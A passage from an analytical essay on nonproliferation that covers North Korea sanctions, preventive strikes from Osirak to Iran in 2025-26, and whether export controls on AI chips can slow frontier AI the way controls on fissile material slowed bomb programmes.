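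China and Russia argued, with some justification, that more sanctions could worsen the suffering of ordinary North Koreans. The ban on textile exports took work from factory employees who had no say in the weapons programme. The bans on machinery and metal goods also covered equipment for hospitals, farms and water systems, and aid agencies faced delays while they applied for exemptions. A 2019 report for the campaign Korea Peace Now estimated that delays and funding shortages in UN aid programmes may have led to nearly 4,000 deaths in 2018, mostly of young children. That figure depends on assumptions about how many people the missing aid would have saved.

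Defenders of the sanctions reply that the resolutions exempt humanitarian work and that the UN later approved exemptions faster and let them last longer. They also blame the North Korean government, which spends heavily on missiles while many of its people go hungry. The famine of the 1990s came before any UN sanctions, and the government's border closure in 2020 stopped more trade and aid than the sanctions ever had.

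The reply shows that the government bears most of the blame, but the sanctions may still have hurt ordinary people, because a government that cares little about their welfare will protect its weapons budget and let them absorb the loss. That risk is a good reason to exempt medical and farming equipment automatically. It is a weaker reason for the relief that China and Russia proposed in 2019 and 2021, which would have lifted the bans on exporting seafood and textiles and on North Koreans working abroad. Lifting these bans would have helped some families, but also the state, which takes much of the proceeds. The 2019 draft would also have let North Korea resume selling statues, which its state studios make for foreign governments.

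### Russia becomes a customer

Russia had little economic reason to protect North Korea before 2022, because trade between them had collapsed with the Soviet Union and never really recovered. The war in Ukraine changed this because Russia needed ammunition, and North Korea had large stocks and factories to make more. According to the Congressional Research Service, North Korea has also reportedly supplied two types of short-range missile. In June 2024 Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a treaty that included a promise of mutual defence, and that autumn North Korean troops arrived in Russia.

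The UN's panel of experts had been investigating the arms shipments. The Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, so a single veto could end it. Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024, with China abstaining, and the panel ended a month later. The sanctions themselves remained because they have no expiry date. To lift them, Russia would need a new resolution, which the United States could veto.

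In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the old panel's work. Its first two reports covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and its cybercrime. The team can publish more freely than the panel, which included Chinese and Russian experts who could dispute its findings. But it has no UN mandate and consists only of the United States and its partners, so a government that does not want to act on a report can more easily dismiss it as one side's case.

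Estimates of what Russia pays North Korea are rough. Olena Guseinova, a researcher in Seoul, estimated in 2024 that North Korea's arms deliveries were worth between $1.7 billion and $5.5 billion. South Korean intelligence reported that Russia was paying about $2,000 a month for each North Korean soldier. For the roughly 11,000 soldiers in the first deployment, that comes to about $264 million a year, more than North Korea's recorded exports in 2018.

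Much of the payment comes as goods instead of money. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, used satellite images to follow North Korean tankers to a Russian port in 2024, and estimated that they collected more than a million barrels of oil in eight months. That is at least twice the yearly cap on refined fuel, which Russia had voted for. Russia is also sharing the military technology that American commanders have warned about, which North Korea would have found much harder to buy with smuggled coal. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy grew by 3.7 per cent in 2024, its fastest growth in eight years.

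## Stopping a programme by force

Unlike sanctions, an attack can destroy a country's reactors and centrifuges in minutes. But to stop a programme, the attacker has to know where the important sites are, hit equipment that takes years to replace, and be able to bear the retaliation. The hardest thing to predict is whether the attack will make the other government so much more determined that it soon makes up the lost time.

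Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and 2007 on nuclear sites in countries without the bomb, most of them during wars already under way. The earliest target was a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for German reactors. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942, but later raids cut its output, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water out of Norway. The plant was worth this effort because Germany had no other source of heavy water. Israel thought Iraq's programme had a similar bottleneck.

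### Osirak

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1975, after France refused to sell it a type better suited to making plutonium. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin then announced that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy now known as the Begin doctrine (*Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

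The strike on Osiraq went about as well as a military operation can, and France never rebuilt the reactor. It is much less clear that the reactor was worth destroying. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made. The last column below is the IAEA's significant quantity, 8 kg, divided by each estimate.

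| Estimate by | Plutonium a year | Years to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 4 |
| France | 4 kg | 2 |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 |

Even these rates assume that nobody interfered. To make enough for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there every day, IAEA inspectors were due at least once a month, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

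After the attack on Osirak, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while weapons work continued elsewhere.

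Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) goes further and concludes that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. She also thinks it forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, so the effects were mixed. A University of Southern California (USC Dornsife) article quotes her describing Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized".

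The evidence that Iraq had a weapons programme before 1981 depends heavily on one witness. Reiter's report that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb comes from the memoirs of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom a former co-author later accused of exaggerating his experiences. Israel did have reason to worry, since Saddam said publicly in 1975 that buying the reactors was the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, but he had made little progress by 1981.

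Defenders of the attack point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States in 1991. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium into enrichment, which proved too difficult. Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that enrichment was going better than Tamsett allows. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Reiter's argument is stronger. The reactor Israel destroyed was a poor source of plutonium and was under inspection, and Iraq replaced it with enrichment work that inspectors missed. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the war that followed stopped the programme.

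### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped build at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. The reactor had not yet started up. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because, he later wrote, attacking a country without warning or public justification would "create severe blowback".

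After the raid, Syria bulldozed the ruins and denied that there had been a reactor, and few governments complained. Because Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, President Bashar al-Assad was under less pressure to retaliate. No evidence has emerged that he tried to build another reactor.

Israel's attack on Syria's reactor is the strongest case for force. Syria had one vital site and depended on foreign builders, so it could not easily start again. Four years after the attack, Syria was in a civil war, during which Islamic State captured much of the province around the site. Nobody can be sure that the reactor would have led to a bomb, but the attack did Israel almost no harm and the delay appears to have been permanent.

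### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. It got into the plant's control system, ran the centrifuges too fast and then too slowly, and hid this from the operators, so for months the Iranians did not know why machines kept breaking. Stuxnet is the closest precedent for threats to sabotage a rival's AI project.

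The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of nearly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that Stuxnet and related operations had delayed Iran by eighteen months to two years. Their estimate is probably too high. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and Natanz produced low-enriched uranium faster in 2010 than in 2009. Natanz might have expanded faster still without the sabotage, so there was some delay, but nobody can measure it precisely.

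Sabotage of this kind has an advantage over bombing, because Iran could not be sure at first that it had been attacked and did not go to war. But the method became hard to repeat after security researchers found the software in 2010 and published how it worked.

### When governments attack

Governments have considered such attacks much more often than they have carried them out. President Kennedy's officials looked at bombing China's nuclear plants and at sending in saboteurs from Taiwan. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s. According to Fuhrmann, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute.

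Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, gathered the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government struck another country's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. They found that governments were more likely to do so if the two countries had fought each other before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged. Israel and Algeria, for example, had never fought a major war against each other, and Israel left Algeria's reactors alone even though relations were poor and some suspected Algeria of wanting a bomb.

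Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict. This confirms the arithmetic, but the result still depends on deciding which plans were serious.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. That seems to clash with the history of North Korea, and Fuhrmann says the likely consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. The discrepancy is probably because their data group governments that planned an attack but abandoned it out of fear with those that attacked. Fear of retaliation may do little to stop leaders from considering an attack but still determine whether they order one.

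### Yongbyon in 1994

In the spring of 1994 Yongbyon was a tempting target because the working reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel rods that North Korea had just unloaded were all at one site, which American satellites had photographed for years. The Pentagon drew up a plan to destroy them from the air, and believed it could do so without spreading much radioactivity. William Perry, the defence secretary, later wrote that the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

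North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces and rocket launchers near the border, about 50 km from Seoul. Only those with the longest range could reach the centre of the city, but they could have killed a great many people before American and South Korean forces silenced them. In March 1994 a North Korean negotiator threatened to turn Seoul into a "sea of fire". Reiter quotes General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea, as saying that after an attack like the one on Osirak, the North Koreans "will be coming south."

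According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, the estimates given to President Clinton that May were that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, as well as enormous numbers of civilian casualties. Luck thought a full war might kill a million people, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans.

These estimates were for a war, not for the strike. North Korea's leaders might have accepted the loss of one site rather than start a war they would almost certainly lose. But Clinton's advisers could not count on that, and even a small chance of a million deaths was a strong reason to try something else. They decided to seek UN sanctions first and reinforce the American troops in the South, although they knew North Korea might see the reinforcements as preparation for an attack.

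On 16 June Clinton and his advisers were discussing how many troops to send when Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il-sung had agreed to freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay. Carter then announced this live on CNN, which annoyed the White House and made it hard to keep pursuing sanctions. The administration added the condition that North Korea not refuel the reactor, and the talks that followed produced the Agreed Framework.

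A successful strike would have destroyed the reactor and buried or scattered the plutonium in the spent fuel. It would have missed any plutonium that North Korea had already separated and hidden, and Kim could still have tried to enrich uranium. The freeze kept the same reactor and fuel out of use without a war. After the freeze ended, an attack became steadily less attractive. From 2003, a raid on Yongbyon alone would have missed the enrichment hall at Kangson, and since its first nuclear test in 2006, North Korea has been able to retaliate with more than artillery.

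### What the attackers hit in Iran

Iran had many more nuclear sites than Iraq or Syria, some of them deep underground. It had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a level with no convincing civilian purpose, although the IAEA had no credible evidence of a coordinated weapons programme. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, hitting buildings and killing nuclear scientists. The United States joined nine days later with its heaviest bunker-piercing bombs.

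The twelve-day campaign destroyed the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and badly damaged the underground plants at Natanz and Fordow, according to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and hit more nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but the two sides still had no settlement in November.

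Estimates of the damage differ widely. The most recent in the table comes from Ephraim Asculai, who spent more than forty years at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission and spoke to Israel National News for *The threat from Isfahan*. The other estimates cover only the 2025 attacks.

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | June 2025 | The programme was "obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary assessment | June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
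| CIA director John Ratcliffe | June 2025 | Key sites would take years to rebuild |
| Pentagon | July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |
| Ephraim Asculai | November 2026 | Perhaps no more than two or three years |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Rebuilding a plant like Fordow would take years, but Iran would not need one if it still had its enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began.

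The separative-work formula shows how little work remains at that level. Making one significant quantity, or about 28 kg at 90 per cent, from natural uranium takes some 5,400 SWU. Suppose Iran started from 60 per cent instead and left tails of 20 per cent. It would need 49 kg of feed and leave 21 kg of tails:

(28 × 1.758) + (21 × 0.832) − (49 × 0.081) = about 63 SWU

One cascade of 164 centrifuges would finish this in about five weeks if each did 4 SWU a year, the rate North Korea claims for its own. In ten months it could turn the whole stock into enough material for nine bombs. Iran would still have to convert the gas to metal and build a working weapon. But one cascade fits in a small hall, and after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran has.

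### Uranium that nobody can check

Until June 2025 inspectors were at Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since. In March 2026 Grossi said that just over 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was probably still in tunnels at Isfahan, and that some more was probably at Natanz. That leaves much of the stock unaccounted for.

Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran* reports that diplomats think the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but that the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

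Inspectors returned to undamaged sites for a time after Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister reached an agreement in Cairo in September 2025. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported that the UN reimposed sanctions on Iran later that month at the urging of European governments, and that Iran stopped carrying out the agreement. In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

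The IAEA's board rejected this argument in June 2026 by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. Its resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), stresses that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In November Grossi again reported that he could not rule out diversion. Inspectors had seen nothing except the Bushehr power station, which they visited in September.

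The board is right about the law, but Iran has a practical reason to refuse, because anything inspectors reported about the surviving uranium would help its enemies choose targets. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the agency's authority as cover. In 2025 the bombing started a day after the board found Iran in breach, and in 2026 the war started a day after a critical IAEA report. Attacks on that scale take far longer than a day to prepare, so the findings did not cause them, but the timing made inspectors appear to be gathering intelligence for the attackers. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes an American offer in November of $20 million for information about the programme, which strengthened that impression.

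### Buying time and teaching others to hide

Supporters of the attacks on Iran can point to a large effect. In early 2025 Iran was adding to its stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium every month, and as far as anyone knows it is not enriching uranium now. Governments can use the delay to negotiate, and some programmes end for unrelated reasons if they are slow enough, as Syria's might have done. The attackers can also strike again, as they did in 2026.

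Critics reply that the attacks gave Iran a better reason to want a bomb. Six months before the first attack, Messmer (2024) noted in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* that Iran's leaders had given no order to build one, and warned that an attack would strengthen those who wanted to. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer argued that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country with one imported reactor may give up if it loses it, but one that has mastered enrichment can rebuild and has many officials and scientists who want to.

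A short calculation shows why the length of the delay matters so much. Suppose a government could build a bomb within a year of deciding to, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that it decides to. The chance that it has a bomb within ten years is

1 − 0.95⁹ = about 37 per cent

An attack that adds two years to the work reduces this risk to 30 per cent if the government is no more determined than before. But if the yearly chance of a decision rises from 5 to 6.4 per cent, the benefit disappears, and at 10 per cent the risk is 52 per cent. An attack that adds five years is much safer, because the yearly chance would have to reach about 11 per cent to cancel the benefit. The numbers are invented, but they fit the difference between Syria and Iran. Attackers therefore seem to face an awkward choice, because striking early causes the longest delays, but that is when there is least evidence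 that the other government wants a bomb at all.

Striking again works only if the attackers can still find the sites, and Iran is learning to hide them. Satellite images taken by July 2026 showed repairs at Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel complex near Natanz, but none at the three main bombed sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb the mountain. *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure After Epic Fury* also found Iran digging new tunnels at one of its missile plants.

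Other governments may conclude that Iran's mistake was to stop just short of a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) points out that stopping there may invite a preventive attack, even though a country in that position hopes its enemies will hold back for fear of provoking it to build one. North Korea did build nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 Trump was offering to meet Kim while the United States was still at war with Iran.

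North Korea's example would be hard for other countries to follow. Its artillery threatened Seoul, which protected it for years before it had a bomb, and China did not want a war on its border. Few other countries could threaten a neighbour's capital while they built a bomb, and a government that tried without such protection would be most likely to be attacked just before it finished.

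## Whether AI chips can be controlled like fissile material

Export controls slowed some bomb programmes because fissile material is hard to make. The specialised chips used to train AI models are also hard to make. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of these chips, which gradually adjust billions of numbers called the model's weights. Developers measure this computing work, or compute, in FLOP, individual arithmetic operations. A government that kept the best chips from a rival might therefore prevent that rival from building frontier AI, the most capable general models of the time.

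*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different to compare. Hatz replies that the comparison can still provide useful concepts, help people recognise policies that won't work, and prompt discussion of ambitious proposals. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show whether governments can control chips.

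### Three objections

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, give three reasons for rejecting the comparison.

A government that restricted AI as tightly as plutonium would give up much more than it does by restricting plutonium, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Weapons are the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is useful in almost every industry, and many of its military uses, such as helping officers make decisions, are not weapons.

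The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, doubts that nuclear technology ever had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated the line, and most proliferation crises, such as the one over Iran's enrichment, have been disputes about where it lay. She is right, but there is far more ordinary trade in AI than there ever was in enriched uranium.

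Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold. Computing power is the closest equivalent to fissile material, but they think rivals can smuggle chips, learn to make them, or get by with fewer as software improves. A suppliers' cartel works only if buyers can't get the product elsewhere.

Their remaining objection is that the strategic value of AI increases gradually as models improve. Even one crude, old bomb transforms a country's strategic position, whereas a model slightly worse than the best is only slightly less useful. They accept that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

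This last point helps the defenders of chip controls more than Horowitz and Kahn allow. A control that lets some material through is worth more when each extra unit matters only a little. Nuclear controls have largely failed if enough plutonium for one bomb gets past them, whereas a shipment of chips that gets past chip controls gives the rival somewhat more computing power, and the controls still keep the remaining chips from it.

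### Uranium and chips compared

The claim that AI has no input to withhold needs more testing, because Horowitz and Kahn make fissile material sound easier to control than it was. They call plutonium and enriched uranium specialised minerals that are not widely available. But both are made in industrial plants, and suppliers mostly withheld equipment. The fairest comparison is therefore between the machines that enrich uranium and the machines that make chips.

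Chip production is much more concentrated than the production of fissile material. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The engineer Gernot Zippe could rebuild a centrifuge in about two years, but no company except ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China.

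China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. For some years, outsiders can therefore control the manufacture of advanced chips better than they ever controlled uranium enrichment. Once the chips leave the factory, however, they are harder to control than fissile material in most respects.

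| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | Many countries can mine uranium, and dozens have reactors or enrichment plants | One company dominates design, one manufacture, and one the key machines |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can find | Gives off no radiation, but large clusters need a lot of power and cooling |
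| Substitutes | A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Older chips in larger numbers, rented chips or better software |
| Shelf life | Thousands of years or more | A few years before newer chips make it uncompetitive |
| Civilian demand | Very small at weapon grade | Most of the market |

Smugglers can hide chips among ordinary electronics, and border officials have no instrument that can detect them the way a radiation detector can detect plutonium. Sastry and colleagues accept in their 2024 report on controlling compute that chips are harder to detect than uranium. A large data centre is harder to hide than a shipment of chips, but inspectors would still have to find out what its chips were doing.

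AI chips become outdated quickly, which favours the supplier. North Korea can still use plutonium it separated in 2003, so nuclear controls that start after a country has made its plutonium have almost no effect. But the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. At that rate, sales in three years will be about sixteen times today's. A country that smuggled in a large stock of chips and then lost its supply would soon fall behind, so chip controls can still have an effect even if they start late.

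Civilian demand makes AI chips harder for a supplier country to restrict than fissile material. Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to sell weapon-grade uranium, but an American company loses a sale for each AI chip that a government keeps out of China. These lost sales have helped to make American export policy unstable.

### What the United States has let China buy

| Date | Change in the American rules |
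|---|---|
| October 2022 | The first controls bar sales of the most capable AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | The controls extend to chips sent to other countries for companies based in China |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody ever enforces |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its competitor AMD agree to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences |
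| January 2026 | Officials start considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse |
| November 2026 | Companies need a licence to supply data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies |

The H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips when the company reported its sales in November 2026. The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* describes the conditions set that January for selling it to China. China could receive at most half as many H200s as American customers bought, an independent laboratory had to examine the chips, and Chinese buyers could not use them for military purposes. Nobody explained how the United States would check the last condition once the chips were in China.

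China's own government then held up the trade. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that approved buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use domestic chips and worried about hidden vulnerabilities. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). North Korea, by contrast, never turned down centrifuges to help its own manufacturers. China's government apparently thinks depending on American chips is more dangerous than going without some of them for a while.

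Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The October 2023 rule did not clearly forbid this, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The US Commerce Department now says such renting was always illegal, although companies did it openly.

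The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, announced the new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect on 19 November. It covers any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). That is about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s, according to a calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting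 GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent complained that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*), which suggests the rented chips mattered. But the policy could change again. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", and that without American chips China would make its own (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). He had also suggested that China might be able to buy the now-banned Blackwell chips in two or three years (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

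### Smuggled chips

Many banned chips reach China anyway. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000, so the low end of that range is well supported. The higher figures depend on guesses about how much smuggling went undetected.

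The median estimate of smuggled compute would be about a third of China's total, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two methods that give totals of 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would make the smuggled share closer to a quarter. These totals are higher than Epoch AI's partly because one of the two methods counts computing power rented from Western companies.

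An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same computing speed. By the median estimate, the 600,000 licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong had almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025.

In the largest criminal case over chip smuggling, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in March 2026. They allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China, $510 million of them within a few weeks in 2025, according to Fox News' *Feds charge 3 in $2.5b scheme to smuggle US AI tech*. Prosecutors say a company in South-East Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also accuses the men of setting up dummy servers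 to fool inspectors. No court has ruled on the allegations, and Super Micro is not a defendant, as Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* (2026) notes.

In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). American officials have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of moving about $2 billion of chips to China. Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, but one of its Malaysian subsidiaries reportedly received large shipments for eight more months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed denies breaking any law, and prosecutors have not charged it. They have charged 17 people in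 six such investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

Trade statistics are further evidence of this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Customs offices sometimes record the same goods differently for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way.

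The front companies and false destinations resemble those of the Khan network. But a smuggled server works once plugged in, while Khan's customers still had to get his centrifuges working.

### China's own chips

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Many of the chips had defects, and they went to many developers, so few had enough for a very large training run. China also had trouble getting chip-making equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need.

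The controls therefore seem to have limited China's production as well as its imports. They also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's chips, which many had avoided while they could get Nvidia's. Horowitz and Kahn expect this kind of substitution to erode the controls, and they are probably right in the long run. North Korea managed a similar substitution with centrifuges, and China has much more money and many more engineers than North Korea.

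### When the same result takes less computing

Software improvements could weaken chip controls even if nobody smuggled a chip. The most detailed plan for limiting training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

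Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. A cap that is meant to prevent the same capability must then fall at the same rate. After three years it would be

10^24 / 3³ = 10^24 / 27 = about 4 × 10^22 FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do that much work in about ten weeks, if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A group could therefore train the model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. The same cluster would need about five years to reach the original cap of 10^24 FLOP.

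*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives a central estimate close to threefold a year. It found that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to fourteen months. Aaron Scher, one of the researchers behind the proposed cap, found a much faster rate for models from 2023 to 2025, but warned when he published his analysis in December 2025 that it might contain major mistakes.

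| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Equivalent of a 10^24 cap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Scher, low | 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Scher, high | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP |

Scher's figures are higher partly because he included improvements made after the main training run. He also measured how little computing power later developers need to match a capability that someone else has already reached. Those developers can learn from the leader's published methods and its model's answers. If a cap stopped the leader, they would have fewer new methods and answers to learn from, so his rates would probably not last for three years.

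There is also some evidence that small models improve more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to the transformer, a model design whose advantage grows with compute. A cap would keep training runs small, and the paper found much less progress at that scale. Threefold a year is a reasonable planning figure, but the evidence is too limited to rule out a rate twice or half as fast.

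Bomb designers can also use less material, perhaps as little as an eighth of a significant quantity, but physics sets a minimum. If AI developers cut the compute they need to a third each year, they would need only an eighth as much in under two years, and nobody knows where the limit is. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as the use of chips. This would be much harder to ask of governments, since they would have to police what researchers think about and publish.

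### A product that anyone can copy

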